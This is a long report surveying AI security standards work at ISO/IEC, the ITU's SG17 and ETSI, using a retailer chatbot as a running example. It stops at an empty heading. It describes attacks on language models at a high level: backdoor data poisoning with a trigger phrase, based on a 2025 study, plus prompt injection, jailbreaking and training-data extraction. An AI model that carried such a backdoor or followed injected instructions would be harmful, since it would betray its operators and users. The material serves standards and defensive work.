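# Security standards for general and generative AI: what exists, who demands them, and where new ones would help

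## What AI security standards are and how a standards body chooses them

A technical standard is a document in which the members of an organisation, called a standards body, set out an agreed way of doing something or the properties a product or process should have. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. It shares its work on information technology with IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, and their joint subcommittee for AI is called SC 42. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and ETSI, a European body with roots in telecommunications, also write AI standards. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes guidance that many companies treat much like standards. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract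 requires it. AI security standards deal with deliberate attacks on an AI system or on the data and model inside it.

### What counts as AI security

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on an AI system's data, algorithms or operations. A secure system keeps its confidentiality (outsiders cannot read what they should not), its integrity (nobody tampers with it) and its availability (it keeps running). They define AI safety as the avoidance of unintended harm, so the two differ by intent. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy wire. A checksum, a short number computed from the text, reveals accidental changes caused by noise, but it does not reveal changes by an attacker who alters the text and computes a new checksum to match. Detecting those requires a code that depends on a secret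 key. An AI system can likewise be safe without being secure, or secure without being safe. A self-driving car can behave well in ordinary traffic and still be open to remote hacking, while a medical system can protect its data from theft and still give biased results.

Published usage doesn't always follow this distinction. Lin and colleagues point out that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use of AI as a safety matter. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) adds accountability to the three classic security properties, and reserves "safety" for ethical, reliable and fair behaviour in line with human values. This is a problem for standards committees, because two of them can claim the same subject when a term has two meanings.

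"AI security" can also refer to the use of AI as a security tool, such as a model that scans network traffic for intruders. This overlaps with protecting AI systems, since an intruder could poison the model's training data so that it fails to detect him. But how well the model catches intruders is a different question from how well its owner protects it.

"General AI" here means AI of any kind, including simple systems such as spam filters. It does not mean artificial general intelligence, the usual name for a system that could match people at nearly every intellectual task. Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, sound, video or code in response to a prompt. A draft amendment to the terminology standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), defines "generative AI" as a field of research and development and has a separate entry for "generative AI system".

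### One chatbot, from design to retirement

Suppose a retailer wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about orders and returns. It takes a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and trains it further on old customer conversations. The retailer also runs a classifier that sorts incoming e-mails into "refund", "delivery" or "complaint" and can output only those three labels.

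At the design stage, before there is a model to attack, the retailer decides which customer records the chatbot may look up, whether it may issue refunds, and who watches for abuse. These decisions determine how much an attacker can reach later. A draft outline that accompanied a Chinese proposal, ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), lists badly assigned responsibility among the risks of this stage. Its example is malicious users, whom the company running the service can manage but the maker of the underlying model hardly can.

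Data poisoning means tampering with a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some fixed share of the data, 0.1 per cent in one well-known experiment. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data, each made of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The poisoned models wrote normally until they met the trigger, then produced nonsense. Those 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text, whereas a 0.1 per cent share would have required about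 155,000 documents of the same length.

Making a model produce gibberish is a mild form of sabotage, and a 13-billion-parameter model is small compared with today's leading models. But Souly and colleagues also poisoned the data used to fine-tune an existing model, so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests, and found that success again depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples. In one of their tests, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. The retailer's old customer conversations are also fine-tuning data, and half of the text in them was written by customers.

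Once the chatbot is deployed, an attacker can steal it by copying the model weights (the learned numbers, which are enough to run the model) from a poorly protected server, or by asking it many questions and training an imitation on its answers.

Prompt injection is the characteristic attack on a model in operation. Instructions hidden in the model's input make it act against the wishes of its user or operator. A customer may type these instructions directly, or they may be placed in a product review or web page that the chatbot reads while preparing an answer, which is called indirect prompt injection. At this stage an attacker can also try to extract training data, such as the address of a customer whose conversation was used for fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues also describe a weaker version, membership inference, which reveals only whether a particular record was in the training set.

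If the retailer retires the system but forgets a copy of the weights or conversations on an old server, whoever finds it can study it for as long as they like, with no operator watching.

| Attack or weakness | Stage of the chatbot's life | Does it threaten a plain classifier too? | How the ISO outline compares it with conventional AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training and later updates | Yes | Same source, worse effects |
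| Model theft | Deployment | Yes | Same |
| Prompt injection | Operation | No; the nearest relative is an input crafted to force a wrong label | Same source, refined |
| Extraction of training data | Operation | Yes | Worse effects, under "training data management" |
| Leftover data and models | Retirement | Yes | Same |

Most of the list is therefore older than generative AI. The ISO outline treats even prompt injection as a refined version of a known problem, hostile input. That is fair up to a point, but an attacker can gain more from a chatbot than from a classifier. A successful attack on a classifier produces one wrong label from a fixed list. A chatbot receives the customer's words and its owner's instructions as one stream of text, so a successful attack can make it do anything it is able to do.

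Data poisoning looks misplaced in the outline. It appears only under "continuous validation", a stage that comes after deployment, while the entry on training data covers copyright and privacy but not tampering. A year later, experiments by Souly and colleagues showed that the danger arises during training.

### Kinds of document, and how they gain force

The wording of a standard determines what an assessor can check. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. An assessor can go through a standard's requirements one by one. Guidance consists of recommendations, so a company can closely follow ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risk, but an auditor would have nothing to certify. A technical report contains neither requirements nor recommendations. The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) limit it to information, such as a survey of the state of the art.

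The requirements in a management system standard, marked by the word "shall", apply to the organisation. ISO/IEC 42001, the one for AI, sets requirements for how a company establishes, maintains and improves its management of AI. A buyer can learn something about a retailer's processes from a certificate, but rather little about whether its chatbot will withstand a prompt injection. Assessing that requires a test method, which specifies how to measure a property so that two laboratories get comparable results. SC 42 is developing a series on AI testing, numbered 42119.

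ISO and IEC publish a technical specification when a subject is still developing. The name is confusing because the document may contain requirements or only guidance. For urgent needs, they also have the publicly available specification, which passes by simple majority and lapses after at most six years unless the committee converts it into another type of document.

A law can give force to a voluntary standard. Sebastian Hallensleben, writing as chair of the committee drafting Europe's AI standards, explains in *Generative AI and international standardization* (2025) that European law states objectives and a harmonised standard gives a technical way to meet them. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has accepted for this purpose. A company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. A company may instead prove compliance another way, but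 this is usually harder. Outside Europe, national bodies may republish ISO and IEC documents as their own. China's AI committee has done so with the international standards on AI terminology and AI management systems, according to SESEC's *Report on the SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025), written by a European standardisation expert posted to China.

When a bank or ministry writes a standard into its tender, a supplier that ignores it loses the sale. The ISO/IEC rulebook lists support for public procurement among the economic benefits that a proposer can claim for a new document. Certification, in which an outside auditor attests that a company meets the requirements, helps buyers who cannot inspect a supplier themselves. AI certification is still new. According to ISO/IEC's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), the subcommittee only then set up a joint group with ISO's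 committee on conformity assessment to write guidance on how certification schemes should work.

### From proposal to publication

ISO tells people who want to start new work that the users of standards choose the subjects and that the choice is never top-down. But only certain bodies can formally propose a new work item: a national standards body, the committee's own secretariat, another committee, a partner organisation with the highest liaison status, or the management of ISO or IEC. A company with an idea goes through its national body. Hallensleben adds that large firms can afford full-time standards experts, who know the procedures and find it easier to advance their employer's agenda, while academics and civil society groups have to fit the work around other duties. In Europe, the Commission can also request a list of standards with a deadline, which is awkward for experts used to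 setting their own pace and choosing their own topics.

The proposer fills in a form, attaches at least an outline and names a project leader. The participating national bodies then vote, normally over twelve weeks. Two conditions apply:

- Two-thirds of those voting must approve. Abstentions do not count, and neither does a "no" without a written reason.
- Enough of the members in favour must also name experts to do the work: four in a committee of up to 16 participating members, five in a larger one.

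The second condition excludes subjects that have broad support but that no one is willing to write about. Objections raised beforehand do not prevent the vote. At its October 2024 plenary, SC 42 sent a proposal on the quality of generative AI output to ballot although Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States objected.

A working group writes a working draft. The committee draft then goes to the national bodies for comment, usually for eight weeks, and most of the technical argument takes place at this stage. The committee aims for consensus, which the rulebook defines as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus need not be unanimous, and the committee's chair judges whether it exists. All national bodies then vote on an enquiry draft over twelve weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the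 participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If it needs technical changes, the national bodies normally vote again on a final draft, on the same terms, before publication. A technical specification can skip the enquiry and needs a two-thirds vote in favour in a single eight-week ballot.

The central office cancels any project that has not reached the final approval stage after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. The committee must confirm, revise or withdraw a first edition within five years of publication, though it can start a revision sooner.

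### A worked example: guidance on risks in generative AI

The proposal for ISO/IEC TS 25568, "Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems", is an example of such a form. China's national standards body, SAC, put forward the first version in 2024, with a project leader from Alibaba. By the time the national bodies voted, between 29 October 2024 and 22 January 2025, the official proposer was SC 42 itself. BSI, Britain's national standards body, invited public comments on its page about the proposal. Hallensleben's article, published eight days after the vote closed, reported that there were no draft international standards on generative AI yet.

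The form has fields for the title and scope, the purpose and justification, the type of document, a timetable, patents, similar work elsewhere, existing standards and the groups that the document would affect. In the version of ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024) that went to the vote, the proposers justified the need by describing what is new about the technology. Generative systems create content, whereas older ones recognise or classify it. They converse in ordinary language, and their output is convincing and partly random. A developer can also adapt one model cheaply and apply it at scale. The proposers listed the resulting risks as easier access to dangerous knowledge, invented facts, leaks of sensitive information, copyright infringement, and prompt-based attacks that "expand the attack surface".

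The proposers then went through 16 existing or planned standards and stated how the new document would relate to each. Their argument rests mainly on two gaps. ISO/IEC 23894 describes how to manage AI risk but includes no objectives or risk sources specific to generative systems. ISO/IEC 42001 has controls (specific safeguards) for AI in general but none specific to generative AI. The proposers added that no standard set out which party is responsible for which risk, from the supplier of data to the company that runs the service, and that it is wasteful to hold someone responsible at a stage where they have no control.

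The proposers make a sound case for a general guide to generative AI risk but a weak one for a security standard. Security is one of eight objectives in their outline, alongside others such as fairness, accuracy and human autonomy. They refer to ISO/IEC 27090, a separate project on attacks against AI systems, for security threats and to its companion, 27091, for privacy. They give no figures on attacks, losses or demand, and their evidence of need is that "the industry has expressed concerns". The rulebook suggests supporting a proposal with global metrics and a simple cost-benefit analysis but does not require either.

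The outline still needed a lot of work. One sentence reads, "Generated knowledge shall fully consider its influence on humans." The word "shall" signals a requirement, but the document was meant as guidance, and no assessor could test for compliance with it.

The project was scheduled to take 24 months, with a committee draft in August 2025 and publication in January 2027. The German standards body DIN records that work began on 12 February 2025 and lists the document under a number marked "CD", for committee draft. SESEC found that the trustworthy AI working group of China's committee includes completing the "China-led" specification among its next steps.

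### What a body has to find out before it starts

The 16-entry list in the TS 25568 form maps existing standards in the usual way. Published documents are easy to count, but work in progress elsewhere matters as much. The ITU has had its own item on generative AI application services, supported by China, Alibaba, China Unicom and Soonchunhyang University in South Korea. The item lists SC 42 as a committee to consult.

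Legal demand needs to be mapped separately because it can lag far behind the technology. The European Commission's formal request for AI standards, dated May 2023, did not mention generative AI because the draft law did not cover it when officials prepared the request. A committee working only from that request would have missed the systems most people now use.

A form tends to capture only one side of market demand. Buyers may want a standard while the people who could write it are busy with other work. Hallensleben reported that the leading AI developers did not give priority to releasing their engineers for standards work. Without those engineers, a committee may draft requirements for systems that few of its members have built.

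A standards committee needs a recent account of the threats. For example, the number of documents an attacker needs to poison a model hardly changes as models grow, so a percentage limit on suspect training data would become looser as training sets get larger. Such a limit seemed reasonable until October 2025.

The hardest thing to judge from a proposal is whether a method is ready to be written down as a standard. Two assessors should be able to check a requirement in the same way. "Restrict who can copy the model file" comes close to meeting that test, but "resist prompt injection" does not until people agree which attacks to try and how many failures to tolerate. For subjects that are still developing, ISO and IEC have the preliminary work item, a study phase that needs no target dates and lapses after 24 months if it leads to no proposal. They also have the technical specification, the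 option the proposers of TS 25568 chose.

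## How the International Telecommunication Union mapped AI security

Study Group 17 (SG17), the ITU's security group, spent 21 months on a preliminary study of AI security, and much of the documentation is public. SG17 is one of the expert committees in ITU-T, the part of the ITU that writes standards, which are called Recommendations. SG17's best-known Recommendation is X.509, the format of the digital certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Governments belong to the ITU as member states, while companies, research institutes and universities can join in other categories. Standing teams called Questions do the drafting. Question 7 of SG17, written Q7/17, covers application security and took on most of the AI projects in 2025.

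### From a survey to a strategy

In February 2024 SG17 held a workshop on generative AI that drew more than 270 people. At the meeting that followed, it set up a correspondence group on AI security, according to ITU-T SG17's *Executive Summary* (2024). Correspondence groups work between meetings, mostly by e-mail and video call, and report back to the full committee. Between September 2024 and March 2025 the group drafted *Artificial intelligence security strategies and standardization landscapes* (2025). In standards work, a "landscape" is a survey of which organizations are already writing which standards.

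Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications then used its *Proposal to initiate a new work item* (2025) to ask SG17 to make the draft an official project. SG17 agreed in April 2025, and the project's title no longer included "landscapes". The project's public entry, ITU-T's *Artificial intelligence security standardization strategies* (2025), divides the subject into "Security for AI", which means protecting AI systems, and "Security by AI", which means using AI to protect other things.

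SG17 also replaced the correspondence group with one that had a wider brief. ITU-T SG17's *LS/i on the establishment of the Correspondence Group on SG17 Strategy* (2025), a formal letter to other standards bodies, lists the new group's six tasks. The group had to map existing and planned work inside and outside the ITU, and write a strategy with a "value proposition" and an analysis of SG17's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. It also had to promote the strategy to other organisations, follow industry trends, call for experts and keep its own brief up to date. The four convenors came from China Unicom, the French technology company Thales, the Chinese research institute CAICT and South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research.

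The proposers of ISO/IEC's guidance on generative AI risk had argued that one document would fill a gap. SG17's group was studying the whole field of AI security and also looking for a role in it for SG17. In April 2025 the aim was to make SG17 "a central contributor" to AI security standards within ITU-T, and by January 2026 it was to make SG17 the lead group there.

In December 2025 SG17 agreed the finished report, now labelled XSTR.AISec, and dissolved the strategy group, whose terms had allowed it to run through 2026. ITU-T SG17's *Executive Summary* (2025) of that meeting lists the report among its non-normative texts, which impose no requirements. A box in ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, written before the meeting, states that the report and a companion study "will lead to new work items on AI security", so SG17 was never likely to conclude that other bodies already covered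 the field.

Outside review came late. On 30 January 2026, SG17 sent the text to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's core protocols. In ITU-T SG17's *LS on the progress of the Correspondence Group on SG17 Strategy* (2026), the group described the text as a draft and asked for comments by 9 March, but it had agreed the report seven weeks earlier, so comments could shape only later versions. SG17 promised to update the strategy regularly, which any map of this subject needs.

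### A standing team for AI security

The main organisational result was a new Question, Q16/17, on AI security. SG17 proposed it in December 2025 and created it at an online meeting on 9 April 2026. Its leaders include two of the strategy group's four convenors, Xiongwei Jia of China Unicom and Naying Hu of CAICT.

Its mandate, ITU-T's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) security*, expands the two headings of the strategy report to four:

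- security of AI, meaning protection against attacks such as model poisoning and unauthorised access;
- security through AI, such as automated threat detection;
- security against the misuse of AI by criminals and other attackers;
- security in AI-enabled applications, in fields such as health care, finance and transport.

Only the first is AI security in the narrow sense of protecting AI systems, although part of the fourth overlaps with it. A standards body can reasonably work on all four, but a team with a mandate this broad has few grounds to reject a proposal. The mandate does cover a system's whole life, from design to retirement, and calls for a clear division of responsibilities between developers, operators, service providers and users. The proposers of the ISO/IEC guidance had found that existing standards lacked such a division.

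The team's mandate also includes exploring an architecture for AI modelled on OSI, which divides computer networking into seven layers so that engineers can standardise each one separately. The AI version would include a "control plane", a separate part of the system that decides what each AI agent may do. An AI agent is a system that takes actions through tools, such as sending mail or running code. People used OSI as a reference model for organising other standards, and an AI equivalent could be useful in the same way even if nobody built a product to match it.

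### Eighteen new projects in one meeting

SG17 met in Geneva from 1 to 10 June 2026 and opened 71 new work items (approved drafting projects). According to ITU-T SG17's *Executive Summary* (2026) of the meeting, Q16/17 received the most, with 18, followed by the Question on identity management, with ten.

ITU-T SG17's *Executive Summary* (2026) of a smaller spring meeting shows that Q7/17 had provisionally accepted nine of the 18 proposals on 2 April, a week before the creation of Q16/17, the Question that received them. Q16/17 therefore did not produce these nine, though the strategy may have encouraged them.

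| Subject | Number of items | What the planned documents cover |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 9 | Calls to tools and other agents; data that agents handle; orchestration software; trust between agents; accountability; threats to one named product |
| Models and their data | 3 | Data of large language models; multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text; records of how a model produced its output |
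| Evaluation | 3 | Security evaluation of AI technology; tests of deepfake detectors; the ability of language models to carry out cyberattacks |
| Retrieval systems | 1 | Models that look up documents before they answer |
| AI service interfaces | 1 | Controls on the connection between an AI service and the programs that call it |
| Physical AI | 1 | AI that acts in the physical world, such as robots |

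Twelve of the 18 items are to become Recommendations and the other six technical reports. ITU-T SG17's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026) describes the items on agents and interfaces, and these descriptions are public because SG17 sent the document to the IETF in June.

The interface project, X.sr-AIapi, covers application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which one program sends requests to another. If the retailer in the earlier example rents its language model from a cloud company, every customer's question passes through an API. The planned Recommendation would set requirements for who may call the service and which functions they may use, alone and in combination. It would also require the provider to keep each session's context separate, log activity and prevent abuse. Drafters can probably make these requirements precise because most of them concern the ordinary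 software around the model. An assessor can inspect activity records or try to log in without permission, and doesn't need to judge how the model will respond to a cleverly worded question.

X.S-AIAI covers how an agent calls on another agent, an outside tool or a reusable component to do part of a job. The drafters plan to identify the threats at each step of the call, then set security requirements and a standard sequence of steps. A related project, X.sg-AIAof, covers orchestration frameworks, the software that coordinates agents in the cloud. It would divide the system into five layers, from the cloud infrastructure up to the application, and state which security controls belong to each. The retailer could use a division like that when negotiating with a supplier over who is to blame for a leak.

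One technical report covers only OpenClaw, a framework for running agents. Its planned list of threats includes prompt injection, misuse of tools, tampering with an agent's memory and leaks between sessions. Software of this kind changes quickly, so the report may be out of date when it appears. SG17 mainly wants to use it to decide, in later documents, what to protect and against what kind of attacker.

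Some of the project descriptions need more thought. Two of the technical reports, one on cryptographic tools for trust between agents and one on an "accountability manifest" for them, are meant to include "normative" content. SG17 classes technical reports as non-normative, so either the document type or the scope is wrong.

SG17's own projects also overlap. It opened a project on "security requirements and guidelines" for AI agents in April 2025, then added one on a "security framework and technical requirements" for autonomous AI agents in June 2026. It now counts 25 items on agents, spread over five Questions. The June meeting assigned other AI projects to the teams for cloud computing, the internet of things and telecommunications applications. So far, the dedicated Question has made it easier to start work on AI security, but that work is still hard to see in one place.

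### How long one document takes

SG17 accepted the proposal for X.2213, on the security of generative AI application services, on 1 March 2024 and aimed to finish it in the third quarter of 2026. It set up the first correspondence group at the same meeting, so drafting ran alongside the mapping.

SG17 is using the ITU's traditional approval procedure for this document. When the study group considers a draft mature, it "determines" the text, meaning it decides to put it to governments. The ITU then asks member states whether the study group may consider the text for approval. According to the ITU's *TSB Circular 104* (2026), the draft goes forward if at least 70 per cent of the governments that reply say yes. A government that says no should give its reasons and suggest changes that would let the work progress. The decision on approval comes at a later plenary session.

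A working party settled the text of X.2213 on 2 April 2026, and SG17 determined it on 10 June, 27 months after accepting the proposal. The ITU then opened the consultation. The project's entry in the work programme, ITU-T's *Security guidelines for generative artificial intelligence application service* (2024), still listed it as "determined" when last updated on 27 July. The drafts that SG17 determined in December 2025 came up for decision six months later, so X.2213 could come up at SG17's next full meeting, in January 2027. Approval then would come almost three years after the proposal. That is close to ISO's 36-month limit, so the ITU is not unusually slow.

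When SG17 accepted the proposal, its list of main topics began with "AI/ML security", but by December 2025 the list began with agents. The summary of X.2213 does not mention agents. It divides the risks into those common to all AI systems, namely threats to data and models, and those specific to generative services, including prompt injection, jailbreaking (persuading a model to ignore its safety rules), hallucinations (invented facts), attacks on APIs and attacks through the supply chain. The grouping is loose, because attackers target the APIs and suppliers of all kinds of software, and hallucinations involve no attacker.

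Few outsiders can point this out before approval, because the ITU restricts the text of ITU-T SG17's *Determined new Recommendation ITU-T X.2213* (2026) to registered users from its membership, according to its record of the document.

X.2211, a draft covering security requirements for all kinds of AI systems, reached the same stage on the same day. ITU-T's *Security requirements for artificial intelligence systems* lists only Korean supporters: the government, Soonchunhyang University, the research institute ETRI and the internet security agency KISA. SG17 calls X.2211 the foundation for its work on agents, but it opened 17 new projects on agents at the meeting that determined the draft, before governments had approved it. If the consultation leads to changes, the drafters of the later documents will have to follow them.

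### The watermarking guideline

SG17 does not approve everything that gets this far. At the same March 2024 meeting, it accepted a proposal for guidelines on digital watermarks, which are marks, usually invisible, that software embeds in a file and can later recover. The proposal, later numbered X.2210, had support from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Ant Group and China Mobile. The draft covers images, video, audio, documents, web pages and databases as well as the output of generative AI. It is meant to help organisations trace leaked data and check that content is intact, and it advises on setting objectives, choosing an algorithm and providing watermarking as a service. Its link to AI security is fairly weak, since most of it would apply without generative AI.

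SG17 determined the draft in December 2025, and governments had until 20 May 2026 to reply to the consultation. The editors issued ITU-T SG17's *6th Revised baseline text for X.2210* (2026) on 31 May, the day before the June meeting opened, and two more revisions followed on 4 and 5 June. On 10 June the plenary approved ten of the eleven texts in the consultation. ITU's *TSB Circular 142* (2026), the official notice of the results, lists the eleventh, the watermarking guideline, as "Not approved". Neither the notice nor SG17's summary of the meeting gives a reason. The revisions suggest that delegates were still arguing over the wording in the final week, but do not show who objected or why.

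Work on a draft can continue after such a decision. In March 2024 SG17 left three other drafts unapproved and deferred them to its next full meeting. It abandoned two of them in June 2026.

### Who contributes, and who needs to listen

Members influence SG17 mainly through written contributions (proposals, draft text and comments). SG17 publishes the number of contributions from each region and country. Some of the counts are fractions, presumably because several countries can share one contribution.

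| Meeting | All contributions | Asia-Pacific | China and South Korea alone | Europe | Americas | New work items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 187 | 154 (82%) | 131 | 18 | 9 | 54 |
| April 2025 | 189 | 169.5 (90%) | 150 | 6.5 | 10 | 40 |
| December 2025 | 221 | 184 (83%) | 160 | 17.5 | 6.5 | 55 |
| June 2026 | 221 | 172.9 (78%) | 150.9 | 28.5 | 9 | 71 |

The figures for April 2025 come from ITU-T SG17's *Executive Summary* (2025) of that meeting. For June 2026, SG17 printed an Asia-Pacific share of 83 per cent, which was the previous meeting's share. Its own counts for that meeting give 78 per cent.

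China and South Korea together supplied just over two-thirds of the contributions in June 2026. The United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, supplied one, down from eight in March 2024. These counts cover all of SG17's work, including connected cars and quantum cryptography, so the balance in AI security alone may differ. But every supporter named for X.2211, X.2213 and the watermarking draft is Chinese or Korean, which suggests the difference is small.

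This is the main reason to doubt how far ITU documents will influence the companies that build the leading models. A developer that took no part in drafting a Recommendation has little reason to adopt it unless a government or customer insists. SG17's documents could still matter in countries whose regulators or state-owned telephone companies use ITU standards, and 54 countries sent people to the June meeting. A government that treats new projects as a matter of national prestige also has an incentive to propose many of them. Two days after the meeting ended, South Korea's science ministry announced that SG17 had approved 14 Korean proposals for new projects, which Asia Business Daily reported under the headline *South Korea Secures Leadership in International Standards for AI and 6G Security*.

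SG17 accepted 55 of its members' 65 proposals in December 2025 and 71 of 78 in June 2026. It reports these rates under the heading of quality, and they may well reflect better preparation. But few proposals fail at this first step, where ISO requires a formal ballot. In June 2026 SG17 opened 71 projects and approved ten Recommendations, with seven more entering a faster procedure, so at that rate its list of unfinished work will grow.

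The group has responded to its critics by recruiting. It had nine invited experts at its April 2025 meeting and 37 in December, when it also reported that Amazon, Thales, Cognizant and the security company Zscaler had joined. State Street, AXA and JPMorgan attended as end users, which SG17 considers strategic in the long term for establishing security standards. European contributions rose from 6.5 in April 2025 to 28.5 in June 2026, of which Britain made 18.5. This broadens the range of views, but Amazon is the only major developer of AI models among the newcomers SG17 named, and American contributions fell again after Amazon joined.

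Cooperation with the IETF matters most for agents, because they would use many of the internet protocols it maintains. SG17 wrote to the IETF about AI security at least three times between November 2025 and June 2026. In the June letter, it asked the IETF's steering group to consider drawing up its own table of overlaps with SG17's projects, since the steering group has "the authoritative knowledge" of what the IETF is doing. The request was sensible, but the strategy group's brief had already included mapping the work of outside bodies, and after two years of mapping, SG17 still could not tell on its own where its projects on agents duplicated the IETF's.

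The IETF replied on 1 September 2026 with *LS/i/r on Agentic AI, prior and after the SG17 5th plenary* (2026). Only registered ITU users can open the ITU's copy.

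## Europe's baseline security standard for AI, ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI adopted a general security standard for AI, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025, six months before SG17 submitted its own general requirements, X.2211, to governments. The ETSI standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), covers all AI, including generative AI, except systems that academics build for research and never deploy. It is 16 pages long and, unlike the ITU's drafts, free to read.

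### From guidelines to a European Standard

In November 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. According to ETSI's *Global Ecosystem* (2024), a draft survey of organisations active in AI security, 21 other national security agencies joined them. The guidelines cover how to design, develop, deploy and operate AI systems, and are mainly for companies that build on a hosted model or use one through an API.

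Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology followed with a voluntary Code of Practice on AI cyber security, which it consulted on in 2024 and published in 2025. Hundreds of organisations and government departments from more than 20 countries responded to the two documents, according to ETSI's magazine article *A world first* (2026).

ETSI's committee on securing AI, which first met in December 2023, took up the British work. In *Polish presidency AI workshop*, the committee's chair, Cadzow (2025), counted 16 publications from its first 18 months. The committee had a draft of the baseline by December 2024 and published it in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. ETSI (2025) described it as 13 principles that expand into 72 "trackable" ones, which are the numbered provisions of the text.

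The finished European Standard still shows its British origin. According to its definition of "end-users", this group exists because "the voluntary Code" places expectations on other parties. The standard contains no such code, so the reference will puzzle readers who don't know the history.

A technical specification needs only ETSI's approval. To make the text a European Standard (EN), ETSI had to consult the national standards bodies of more than 30 countries, which could comment and vote. This procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025. Unlike a specification, an EN also creates duties for those bodies. They had until 31 March 2026 to announce EN 304 223, and until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicted with it.

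Some countries moved much faster. Estonia's edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), took effect on 31 December 2025. Slovenia published its own on 6 January 2026, according to the iTeh Standards entry of the same title (2026).

These duties bind standards bodies, and companies remain free to ignore the standard. In practice, a ministry in Tallinn and a bank in Ljubljana can cite the same standard in their tenders, and no national body can keep a rival baseline. Only conflicting national standards have to be withdrawn, so ISO/IEC and the ITU can still publish different requirements. Following EN 304 223 does not give any presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act, although ETSI (2025) has mapped its work to that law.

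The UK government announced in a January 2026 notice on wired-gov that it would soon change its Code of Practice to match the European Standard, which grew out of that code.

### Roles and principles

ETSI divides the duties among three roles. A Developer creates or adapts an AI model or system. A System Operator builds it into an organisation's infrastructure or keeps it running. A Data Custodian controls who may use the data and keeps it intact. One company can hold several roles.

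The standard also defines two groups it is meant to protect. End-users are the staff or consumers who use the system, and their one duty is to protect sensitive data from unauthorised access. Affected Entities are people and technologies that may never interact with the system. The definition describes them as "not directly affected by AI systems", which is nearly the opposite of what the name suggests and apparently went uncorrected during the three months of national consultation.

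The 72 provisions fall under 13 principles in five phases of a system's life. Forty-nine provisions contain at least one "shall", and the other 23 contain only recommendations.

| Phase | Principle | Provisions with a "shall" | Recommendations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as performance | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 5 | 2 |
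| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and affected entities | 4 | 1 |
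| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | 2 | 0 |

In the design phase, organisations must cover AI threats in their security training and tailor it to each person's job. Before deciding to build a system, they must document the business need and the security risks. They must assess outside components and give the system only the permissions it needs in other systems. They must do threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack the system) and repeat it whenever a setting changes. Developers must manage the risk from unused features, such as image input in a model used only for text. The provisions on human oversight are mostly advice, but a company that relies on oversight as a safeguard must build technical measures to support it.

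By far the most ambitious design provision requires Developers and System Operators to build systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks", unexpected inputs and system failure.

The standard's section on the development phase is the longest. Companies must keep an inventory of their models, data and other assets, and adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI. The standard also recommends that system operators "ensure that a known good state can be restored." Companies must separate development environments from the rest, and "implement and publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy", so that outsiders know where to report a weakness. Anyone who uses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing. Developers must test everything they release, record where public training data came from, and publish cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that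 let a recipient check that nobody has altered a model file. A separate ETSI document, TS 104 033, covers the underlying computing platforms.

At deployment, System Operators must explain to users how the system will use and store their data, and where it is likely to fail. The standard only recommends that they help users after a security incident.

In the maintenance phase, recommendations outnumber requirements. "System Operators shall log system and user actions", but they only "should analyse their logs" for signs of a breach, so an operator can meet the requirement without ever reading the logs. Similarly, operators must test a system before deploying it but only "should" use independent testers.

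When a company retires a system, it must involve the Data Custodians and securely delete the data and configuration details. A related provision requires a company that decides to "transfer or share ownership" of a model to securely dispose of it, which makes sense after a sale but not if two owners plan to keep using it.

ETSI EN 304 223 mentions prompt injection only once, in the introduction. Its provision on threat modelling names data poisoning and two attacks that reveal training data. Operators of generative systems therefore have to infer that broader phrases such as "adversarial AI attacks" and "unexpected inputs" cover prompt injection.

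### A support chatbot on another firm's model

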